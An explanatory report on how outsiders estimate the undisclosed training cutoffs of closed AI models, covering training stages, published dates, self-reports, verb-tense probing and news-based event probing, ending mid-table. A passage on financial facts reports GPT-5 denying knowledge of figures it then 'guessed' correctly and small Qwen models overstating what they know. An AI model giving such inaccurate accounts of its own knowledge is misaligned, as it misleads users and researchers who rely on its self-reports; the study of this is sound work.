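# Estimating the Undisclosed Training Cutoffs of Closed AI Models

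## What a training cutoff is and why it is hard to see from outside

A training cutoff is the date at which a language model's training text ends. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from enormous collections of writing to predict the next word or word fragment, and they generate text by doing this repeatedly. A model does not keep learning on its own after training, so if its training text ends in January, it cannot have learned from that text who won an election in March.

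Some developers publish their training data, so anyone can look up the latest date in it. Most of the best-known models, however, are closed. Outsiders can send them questions but cannot inspect their training data or their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often state a cutoff for a closed model, but sometimes they give none. Even a stated date leaves much uncertain, because a single model can have several cutoffs.

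### Training stages and their dates

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) from web pages, books and code, and adjust its weights to make it better at predicting the next token. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. Much of the web text comes from Common Crawl, an open archive that releases a new batch of pages, called a dump, about once a month.

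Continued pretraining takes an existing model and trains it further on newer or more carefully chosen text. It appeals to developers because it takes less computation than retraining from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 monthly web dumps in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. On general web text, their best recipe nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and needed 2.6 times less computation. A developer who updates a model this way may add only a small amount of recent text to a model whose original training data is years older.

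Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward outputs that people or automatic checkers rate highly (reinforcement learning). This material can be much newer than the pretraining text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer's cutoff may refer to the pretraining data alone, while user ratings from later months still add a little information about the world.

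The data used in different stages of training can end many months apart, as it does for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model whose developer releases the weights and large parts of the data. NVIDIA (2026) dates the end of its pretraining data to September 2025 and the end of its post-training data to May 2026, and released the model on June 4, 2026. Someone who knew only the pretraining date would think the model was eight months behind at release, while someone who knew only the post-training date would expect it to cover that winter's news, which may have appeared only incidentally in synthetic exercises on code, mathematics and tool use. NVIDIA's account is unusually open, but it also lists the model's dates as December 2025 to April 2026, which is inconsistent with using data from May.

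Developers of closed models describe their training data more vaguely. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, possibly with some user data. Synthetic text is hard to date because a passage that a newer model wrote about 2015 may contain facts from much later.

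The training stages affect a finished model in different ways. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with two pretraining stages. The researchers gave it sentence openings such as "In 2019 there" and recorded whether it continued in the past tense or in the present or future. The model's implicit current year is the first for which it favors the present or future. For the smaller version, this was 2021 after the first stage and 2023 after the second; for the larger, it was 2022 and then 2024. Before post-training, answers to direct questions about the current year were scattered, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, both versions answered 2023 every time. The year a model gives when asked and the year implied by its verb tenses can therefore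 come from different data.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

| Date | Meaning | Who can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Data end date | Date of the newest item used in any stage of training | The developer |
| Reported cutoff | Date the developer gives for the end of the training data or of the model's reliable knowledge | Anyone who reads the documentation |
| Effective cutoff | Date after which the model's measured knowledge of a given source or topic falls away | Anyone who can test the model |
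| Release date | Day on which the developer makes the model available | Anyone |

A model has one data end date but many effective cutoffs, an idea introduced in *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). For example, its knowledge of tax law may stop earlier than its knowledge of football. The reported cutoff can be earlier or later than the data end date. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the reported cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, and that it does not guarantee the model saw nothing later.

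A model's release date is the firmest limit on its training cutoff, though a loose one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as both the end of the training data and the limit of reliable knowledge, and June 9, 2026 as the release date, so someone with only the release date could place the end of the data more than four months too late. Paleka and colleagues treat release as a strict upper bound on what the weights contain, since nearly all providers do not change a version's weights afterward. In *LLMLagBench*, a test of models' knowledge of dated news, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) consider the bound hard for models with downloadable weights but less reliable for models that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's interface. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust that the provider has not changed the weights while keeping the same name.

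The data end date is the hardest of the four to observe, because a single late item can determine it. For example, in *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books, chosen because they were apparently written before 1840. A later audit of the data found prefaces and editors' notes from as late as the 1920s, and a few whole books that probably postdate 1840. Liu's tests on the model itself revealed none of this. Outsiders can therefore at best estimate a cutoff range, meaning the earliest and latest data end dates that the evidence allows.

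### Why knowledge thins out before the data ends

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. News reports come first, then analyses, encyclopedia entries, court rulings, textbooks, and passing mentions in articles about something else. A web crawl from the month after the event contains only the earliest of this writing.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a developer's crawl ends on December 31, 2025. One month after an event, people have written 10% of what they will eventually write about it. The share rises to 20% after three months, 35% after six, 55% after a year and 80% after two years. Suppose also that the model answers questions about an event reliably once its data contain 300 documents on it. The table gives the number of documents in the crawl for a minor event (400 documents eventually written), an ordinary one (1,000) and a major one (10,000).

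| Date of the event | Time before the crawl ends | Minor | Ordinary | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2025 | 1 month | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
| End of September 2025 | 3 months | 80 | 200 | 2,000 |
| End of June 2025 | 6 months | 140 | 350 | 3,500 |
| End of December 2024 | 12 months | 220 | 550 | 5,500 |
| End of December 2023 | 24 months | 320 | 800 | 8,000 |

The model can answer questions about the major event even if it happened at the end of November 2025. Among the dates in the table, the latest ordinary event it can answer questions about is from June 2025, and the latest minor event is from December 2023. A single crawl has therefore produced effective cutoffs almost two years apart. An outsider who tested only ordinary events would place the end of the data half a year too early. Real models have no sharp threshold at 300 documents, so their ability to answer declines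 gradually instead of stopping abruptly as it does in the example.

Real collections do contain documents about much earlier events. *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 survey of open training collections, estimated that documents from the previous five years dominated two of the web collections it examined, but a recent document need not be about recent events. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) dates documents on disaster risk separately from the disasters they describe. Of the documents with a known year, 73.1% date from 2010 to 2021, but only 44.8% of the dated disasters in the collection fall in those years. More than a fifth of the disasters happened before 2000, while only 67 of the 6,426 dated documents are that old. Policy reports revisit old disasters as case studies, so the imbalance is probably larger in them than in news.

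Training experiments show the same delay inside models. Li and colleagues' models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best only after training on dumps from years later. The researchers conclude that models can learn such facts from later dumps, possibly because Common Crawl's copies of Wikipedia pages lag behind Wikipedia itself.

In Liu's historical model the delay stretches over decades. Liu measured how badly the model predicted each decade's entries in a twentieth-century history of the Qing dynasty, relative to a modern model. The ratio rose from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the dynasty, which Liu describes as "a ramp, not a step". The rise begins before 1840 because officials did not compile the court chronicles of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856, too late for the training data. Knowledge of people fades earlier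 still, because biographers write after the fact. Liu had the model choose a historical person's courtesy name, a second name that educated Chinese used, from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 82% of the time for people who had died before 1800 but only 43% for those born between 1760 and 1800, even though most of their adult lives could fall before the cutoff. People write about events sooner on the web than Qing historians did, so delays in current models would not be this long, but they have the same cause.

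When a fact changes, a model may keep giving the old answer even though its training data includes the new one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. Most models that know the new map still answer a plain question with the old one, perhaps because so much older text describes it. A tester who relied on those answers would think the training data was older than it is.

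### What outsiders can measure

Researchers can search the training data of a fully open model. If only the weights are open, they can still compute the probability that the model assigns to any text. A closed model always returns answers, and some interfaces also return the probabilities of the tokens it generated. Those probabilities are not enough to score an existing document, which requires the probability of every token in that document.

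Such scores usually take the form of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all tokens before it) ).

If a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty per token is then roughly that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. If it had given each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity on a dated text suggests that the training data included that text or others like it.

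The suggestion can mislead, so it helps to distinguish contamination from memorization. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Memorization means that a model has retained a particular text's wording closely enough to reproduce it, or to predict it far better than comparable texts. Either can occur without the other, since a model may be trained on a test question once and retain nothing of it, or memorize a famous speech that appears in no test. Memorization can also be mistaken for broader knowledge. Of all the models that Liu compared, the one that predicted the Qing history best was a small model whose training collection included that book.

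A model's answers alone are also an unreliable guide to its cutoff, because post-training often teaches it to decline questions about events after a certain date. Pęzik and colleagues warn that it may decline even when its pretraining data cover those events. Nobody outside the company can check an estimate for a closed model against the training data. Marc Marone, one of the researchers behind *Dated Data*, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team tried its method on some closed models but could not verify the findings as it had for Ai2's open OLMo.

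### Search and system prompts

Live search is one source of recent information outside training that can spoil any method that relies on what a model says. Many chatbots look up current web pages before they answer, so a correct answer about last week's news may come from those pages and can't be used to estimate the model's training cutoff.

The other is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message, usually out of sight. Providers use it to supply newer facts. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt of Anthropic's chatbot reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, although the model's reported cutoff was November 2024. A more recent Anthropic prompt includes a notice about the company's suspension of access to two models on June 12, 2026, under US export controls, and the return of access on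 July 1. Anthropic says in the notice that these events fall after the training data and that the model knows of them only from the notice. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the same passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. A tester who asked the chatbot about the suspension without knowing of the notice would place the end of the data in July 2026 or later.

Testers can avoid much of this by using the developer interface, usually called the API. In its evaluations, Anthropic distinguishes between Claude through the API, with no added instructions, and Claude on its website, where a system prompt applies. Search must also be off, and outsiders still rely on the provider's word that nothing else reaches the model.

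### What depends on the date

The most direct consequence of a training cutoff is that a model's answers can be out of date. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a test with 363 multiple-choice questions on COVID-19 treatment advice that had changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a US guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data presumably ended before the newer version, scored significantly lower than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored above 90%. The later models are also more capable in general, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap. The study also had to presume the training windows of the closed models, because outsiders do not know them.

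Whether a test score is valid also depends on when the training data end. If the test's questions and answers were online before then, a model may score well because it saw them in training (contamination). Forecasting tests are especially vulnerable, because researchers often ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. If the data run three months past the reported cutoff, every question about those three months may measure recall instead of forecasting.

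The date now also matters legally. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, and a regulator who doubts the dates in that summary needs some way to test them.

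## What developers and the models themselves say about the cutoff

The simplest way to date a closed model is to look up its developer's published cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists one date, a "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026. The date is specific to the day, but it is unclear from the label whether it marks the end of the training data or of reliable knowledge.

Anthropic publishes a reliable knowledge cutoff and a training data cutoff as separate dates. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, they are five months apart. The Fable 5.1 page gives Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge cutoff as February 2025, and the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives its training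 data cutoff as July 2025.

The date to use depends on the purpose. Someone who needs answers about the spring of 2025 should go by the February date and choose another model. The July date is the right one for writing a test that Haiku 4.5 cannot have seen, because the training data could include questions published between March and July.

Anthropic's *Models overview* gives only one date for each of the company's newest models. The table lists these published cutoffs with the date of each page version, because developers revise the pages.

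| Developer and model | Published cutoff | Page as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | "Knowledge cutoff": April 30, 2026 | September 4, 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | Reliable knowledge: June 2026; training data: June 2026 | September 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reliable knowledge: February 2025; training data: July 2025 | September 1, 2026 (reliable knowledge); June 12, 2026 (training data) |
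| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | One date for each: June 2026 | November 20, 2026 |

The overview refers readers to Anthropic's Transparency Hub for both dates. The hub's October 2, 2026 version had a cutoff entry for Claude Opus 5 but none for five newer models, including Opus 5.5.

Other developers gave one date or none when Pęzik and colleagues collected their statements in 2025. Google gave January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI November 2024 for Grok 4, and Meta August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout. Pęzik and colleagues recorded no developer date for 12 of the 35 models in the collection, including every model they tested from DeepSeek, Mistral and Amazon.

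A developer's documents can also disagree with each other. AI21's documents give two cutoffs for Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and August 2024. Pęzik and colleagues list January 2025 as Anthropic's date for Claude Sonnet 4, but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as describing internet data "as of March 2025". Both dates may be right if January is the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. For gpt-oss, two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 as OpenAI's date, while other sources give June. Anyone who copies a cutoff from a list should check which document it came from and what the date refers to.

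### What a published date leaves out

OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-4 did not cover all of the model's training data. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) says that the vast majority of the pretraining data ended in September 2021, but a footnote adds that the pretraining and post-training data both contained a small amount of newer material. Outsiders could not tell how recent that material was or what it was about.

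A small amount of late data adds little to a model's information about the world, so the September 2021 date was still useful to most users. Late data matters far more to someone testing the model, because a single late web page can contain the answers to a whole test. A correct answer about an event in 2022 also would not have shown that the September 2021 date was wrong.

Giving separate dates for knowledge and training data does not entirely solve this. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives May 2026 for both, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, mentions data collected up to July 2026. These dates may be compatible, since a company can collect old text later, or collect post-training examples that contain no news.

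Researchers still rely on published cutoffs, because they often have nothing better. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether six models could rediscover the main idea of a research paper by asking yes-or-no questions. It used 200 papers that first appeared after August 31, 2025, later than all six models' reported cutoffs, and excluded newer models because they might have been trained on the papers. Before asking any questions, every model guessed the ideas very poorly, which suggests that none had memorized the papers. The papers could still have been in the training data, because a model trained on a paper without memorizing it might also guess poorly.

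### What models answer when asked

If the developer gives no date, another option is to ask the model. Pęzik and colleagues asked all 35 of the models they studied. The table compares some of the answers with the developers' dates.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 |
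| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 9, 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The paper gives two dates for Grok 4, November in the text and October in a table. Either way, the model's answer was about a year too early. The answer from gpt-oss-120b was almost three years too early.

Of the 23 models whose developers stated a cutoff, 6 gave the same month as the developer, 17 gave an earlier date, and none gave a later one. Four of the six matches were Llama models. A self-reported date in this collection is therefore better evidence that the training data extend at least to that date than that they end there.

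Closely related models also gave very different answers. Mistral Medium 3 gave its cutoff as December 2023, while Mistral Medium 3.1, released three months later, gave November 2024. Yet on Pęzik and colleagues' questions about dated news, the two models' scores fell at the same points. Anyone relying on the models' answers would have concluded that Mistral had added almost a year of data, but the news scores showed no sign of this.

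### Why a model cannot look up its own cutoff

A model's weights do not include a list of its training documents or their dates. When someone asks for its cutoff, the model generates a likely answer, as it does for any other question. That answer may come from post-training examples that give a date, from web pages that describe older chatbots, or from a date the developer put in the system prompt.

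Web pages about older chatbots could explain the answer from gpt-oss. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both had a reported cutoff of September 2021, and by 2024 the web contained many conversations in which ChatGPT gave that date. A newer model trained on such text could easily repeat it. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the training data. Pęzik and colleagues suggest two other explanations: OpenAI trained the model to be very cautious in describing its knowledge, or the model is bad at judging that knowledge.

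A model that tried to infer its cutoff from what it knows would probably also place it too early, because its training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff.

van Adrichem and colleagues showed by experiment how strongly post-training can affect such answers. They asked about the current year instead of the cutoff, but a model has no calendar and must answer that from training too. They took the smaller pretrained OLMo 2 model and repeated its supervised fine-tuning with altered examples. With the original examples, the model answered 2023. When the researchers removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, it answered 2021. When they added a constant to all the four-digit numbers, its answer moved by the same amount. Adding 200, for instance, produced a model that gave the year as 2223.

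The pretraining data was the same in every version, so a developer can change the date a model states without changing when most of its knowledge ends. A developer may do this by accident if the examples are old.

A system prompt can have the same effect. The researchers told models that it was currently a given year, testing all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt repeated the given year 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. Some developers supply a date this way. For example, Llama 3's system prompt includes the current date.

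A match between the model's answer and the developer's date is weak confirmation, because the developer may have taught the model that date.

### Verb tense as a clue to the year

The verb tense a model chooses is harder to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the test described earlier, which uses openings such as "In 2019 there", on 13 open models that had only been pretrained. They compared the year the test implied for each model with the year its pretraining data ended. The test gave the right year for four models, too early a year for eight, and too late a year for one. The average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for an older method based on perplexity.

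Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. It also produced one estimate of January 2029 for a model whose data ended in December 2023.

When the researchers gave the specially fine-tuned OLMo 2 a false current year, its tenses matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. The model that gave the year as 2223 still used the past and future tenses as if the year were 2022. Some newer models adjusted their tenses more often. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, shifted its tenses to the requested year in 53.3% of cases.

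The researchers also found a single direction in the larger OLMo 2 model's internal activity, at the position of the year in the sentence, that carried the information about tense. Replacing the activity for one year with the activity for another changed the verb that followed. They found no comparable mechanism for questions about the current year, for which different parts of the model mattered depending on the wording. This fits their other results, in which editing the weights to change the tenses left the stated year almost unchanged.

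Verb tense is a promising clue to a closed model's cutoff, but it has not been tested on closed models. The researchers measured its accuracy by reading next-word probabilities from models that had not yet gone through post-training, and developers of closed models rarely offer access to either. A tester could instead ask a chatbot to complete the sentence many times and count how often it uses each tense. Nobody has shown how accurate that would be, and all 13 models in the accuracy test had data ending in 2023 or earlier. Even if the method were as accurate on closed models, it gives only a year, so it could not settle a dispute over a few months.

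### What models know and what they say they know

A tester can also ask a model whether it knows about a particular event. If the answer is no, the event seems likely to fall after the cutoff. Financial researchers care whether this works because they often test a model's forecasting on past prices. To exclude prices in its training data, some ask the model what it knows or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier.

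Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested these precautions with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve. Each fact appears in four multiple-choice questions. For inflation in June 2023, they work like this:

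1. The model chooses among 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
2. The model recalls the figure. Each value now appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing.
3. The model predicts the figure, again choosing between knowing the outcome and not knowing it.
4. The model does the same after an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

Some of these questions are easy to answer without remembering the month in question, because many figures barely change from month to month and repeating the previous value is often good enough. The researchers therefore measured knowledge only on numerical facts for which this doesn't work, plus the interest-rate decisions, which left 1,340 facts. For the rate decisions, they gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight, because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months. Guessing would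 score about 27% overall.

GPT-5 answered 76% of the 1,340 facts correctly but claimed to know only about 45% of them, judging by the researchers' breakdown. The headline figure of 38% covers all 2,226 facts, so comparing it with the 76% somewhat overstates the gap. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. For example, it said that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then "guessed" the correct $55.51.

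GPT-5's denials were a poor guide to what was in its training data. Its accuracy dropped after the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's reported cutoff of September 2024. It denied knowing 46% of the facts up to that point but answered 75% of those correctly, so a tester who took every denial as a sign of missing data would have been wrong about hundreds of facts. It denied knowing nearly all later facts and got 33% of them right, which is close to guessing.

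The denials were still somewhat informative, since GPT-5 was right about 95% of the facts it claimed to know, compared with 61% of those it said it did not know. Other models overstated what they knew. Two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but answered only 36% to 37% correctly.

Qian and colleagues also compared four dates for each of the larger models. They counted a model's knowledge as ending in the last quarter when its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above the midpoint between guessing and its 2015–2020 accuracy. They counted its claims to knowledge as ending in the last quarter when it claimed knowledge at least half as often as in 2015–2020.

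| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Model's own answer | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

For GPT-5 the four dates nearly coincide, so asking the model for its cutoff would have given a good estimate. For Llama-3.3-70B, claims of knowledge continued for seven quarters after actual knowledge had faded, and both ended before the cutoff date that Meta and the model give.

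Meta's date may still be right despite the Llama result. Monthly financial figures are obscure, and the model got only 32% of the economic ones right, so its accuracy had little room to fall. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the model's knowledge lasted until September 2023. The quarters also depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered it from one half to one third, the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grew from one quarter to six quarters, though GPT-5's dates moved by at most one quarter.

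The fourth question shows that telling a model to answer from an earlier date changes how often it labels outcomes as already known, but does not give it an earlier cutoff. With this instruction, GPT-5 labeled 1% of the outcomes as already known, down from 39% when it made predictions without a date, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama-3.3-70B's share fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled more outcomes as already known after the instruction, again with almost no change in accuracy.

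## Dating a model by asking about events

In event probing, a tester asks a model about many events with known dates and finds when its correct answers stop. The tester doesn't have to trust the model's stated cutoff or its claims about what it knows. The method needs only ordinary access, so it works on closed models, and it is most useful when a developer gives no date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. Anyone who wants to compare those models' scores on older and newer tasks has to probe for a cutoff first.

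### A test built from the news

Pęzik and colleagues built LLMLagBench, their test of dated news, in four steps:

1. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had covered each story they selected.
2. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, draft about 8,400 questions from the articles.
3. They checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event. That is about seven questions a week.
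4. They put every question to every model, with instructions to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" when it did not know.

They accepted questions like who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because anyone can answer it from a calendar. They also rejected an April 2022 question about the winner of the 2021 Grand National because the answer was already a year old.

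DeepSeek-V3 also grades the answers. An answer scores 0 if it has nothing in common with the reference answer, 1 if it partly agrees and 2 if it fully agrees. Two people graded 500 of the questions as a check, and their agreement with DeepSeek-V3 was high (0.81 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). DeepSeek-V3 marks refusals and evasive answers in a separate pass, because "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

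### How a changepoint method finds the drop

In date order, a model's grades form a noisy series of 0s, 1s and 2s. To find where the average falls, Pęzik and colleagues use PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), a method introduced by Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. A changepoint is a place in a series where its statistical properties change. PELT cuts the series into segments at m changepoints, choosing both their number and their positions to minimize

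C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + β × m.

The cost C measures how badly a single description, such as one average, fits the scores in a segment. More cuts always allow a better fit, so without the penalty β the method would cut almost everywhere. The penalty limits it to cuts that improve the fit by more than β.

PELT does not need to try every combination of cuts. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s scores. Then

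F(s) = the minimum, over every earlier position t, of F(t) + C(scores t + 1 to s) + β,

where t is the position of the last cut before s. PELT works through the series from the start and permanently drops any t that can no longer be the best last cut. This pruning saves time without changing the answer. For 1,713 scores speed hardly matters, but it does help that the tester need not decide in advance how many drops to look for.

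The number of drops still depends on β, and Pęzik and colleagues give no value for it in their description of the method. They call the drops statistically significant, but minimizing this cost function is not a significance test.

### Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b

Three of the 35 models in the study show how different the results can look.

| Model | Breaks | Average score in each segment | Refusals in each segment | Developer's date |
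|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 18, 2024; January 1, 2025 | 1.67 before the first break | 6.5% at first, 77.0% at the end | November 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 19, 2023; December 16, 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 28.7%, 46.8%, 95.1% | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | September 3, 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 5.9%, 32.2% | July 2024 |

Grok 4 is the simplest case. It answered questions about almost four years of news well, then its scores collapsed within weeks of the cutoff date xAI gives. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell twice. The second drop is also close to its developer's cutoff date, but the first came almost two years earlier.

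The break for gpt-oss-120b comes ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff of mid-2024, but the model's scores fell gradually. On Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard, it averaged 0.79 for events in 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. If OpenAI's date is right, the 2025 average reflects only lucky guesses and grading errors. The 2024 average is about twice as high, so the model probably learned a little about that year. In that case, the break marks where its knowledge became thin, and its training data may well run to mid-2024.

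A model's size also affects the result. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff of both Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, but the last break is in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused 87% of the questions and scored so low throughout that PELT found no break. Qian and colleagues had the same problem with small models trained only on text from before known dates. On questions about financial facts, these models scored close to chance on both sides of their cutoffs, so the method could not have dated them.

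### Do early breaks mark training phases?

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two breaks may correspond to two phases of training, first on data up to early 2023 and then through selective updates or continued pretraining on limited later data. This is plausible, since developers do train models this way. But if such breaks reflected each company's training schedule, they should fall at different times for different companies.

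Instead, 13 of the 35 models have a break between February 12 and February 26, 2023. They come from nine developers: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same two weeks. Something the models share, such as the questions or the web, is a more likely cause.

The monthly scores on the leaderboard suggest that the questions caused the break in late February. A break at that point means that scores fall from about March, and even several models without a break there scored poorly in March 2023.

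| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 | Break in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.36 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.54 | No |
| GLM-4.5 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.39 | No |
| Kimi K2 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.96 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.89 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.79 | No |

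Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by more than half in March and had almost recovered by May. Since each month has only about 30 questions, a few unusually obscure stories would explain why so many companies' models did badly in March, while a gap in training data would not. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which answer more of the news questions correctly overall, scored only slightly lower that month.

August 2021 has a similar dip. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.34 on events from July, 0.79 on those from August and 1.39 on those from September, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost the same pattern. The dip cannot mark a training cutoff, because both models' scores recovered in September.

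Hard questions cannot be the whole explanation, because some models' scores never fully recovered. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.31 for 2022, 1.03 for 2023 and 0.88 for 2024. People are still writing about recent events when a crawl ends, which would produce a slow decline like this one. Cheng and colleagues found other causes of early cutoffs in web data, including old pages in new crawls. PELT detects abrupt shifts between segments, so it can only represent a slow decline as a step, and a run of hard questions can determine where that step falls.

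A model's average score can fall because it refuses more questions, even if its answers are no worse. If each of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals scored 0, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 both before and after the February 2023 break (1.25 divided by 0.713, and 0.93 divided by 0.532). The drop in its overall score therefore came from more frequent refusals, either because the model knew less or because post-training had made it more cautious about recent years. For gpt-oss-120b, the same calculation gives 0.77 before its break and 0.28 after, so its answers did get worse.

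An early break on this test is therefore weak evidence of a training phase. Asking a second set of questions about the same months would help to identify the cause. If the February 2023 breaks disappeared, that would mean the original questions had caused them.

### Recalling what the market did

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, dates models in a different way. The aim is to find out whether a model that makes "forecasts" about past months already knows what happened next. Jia tested 15 models from seven companies on the months from January 2005 to June 2026. The part of the test that dates a model works as follows:

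1. The tester gives the model a date and nothing else, and asks for the market outcome that followed. The model answers 20 times at temperature 1.0, a setting that lets its answers vary.
2. The recall rate for the month is the share of the 20 answers in which the model supplies an outcome.
3. The measured cutoff is the last month with a recall rate above 0.1, meaning at least 3 answers out of 20.
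4. As a check against guessing, the tester compares the recalled direction with the real one in the months before the cutoff. If the model is right no more often than chance, it gets no measured cutoff.

The check excluded three small Llama models, which were right in 43% to 50% of months. They kept giving outcomes for months well beyond their training data, so without the check their estimated cutoffs would have been far too late.

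The measured cutoffs of the other 12 models range from December 2023 (Llama 3.1 70B) to October 2025 (Claude Sonnet 5), a spread of 22 months. A researcher who used one calendar period as "after the cutoff" for all of them would be testing some models on months covered by their training data. Seven of the 12 have an official cutoff date for comparison.

| Model | Measured cutoff | Developer's date | Difference |
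|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months early |
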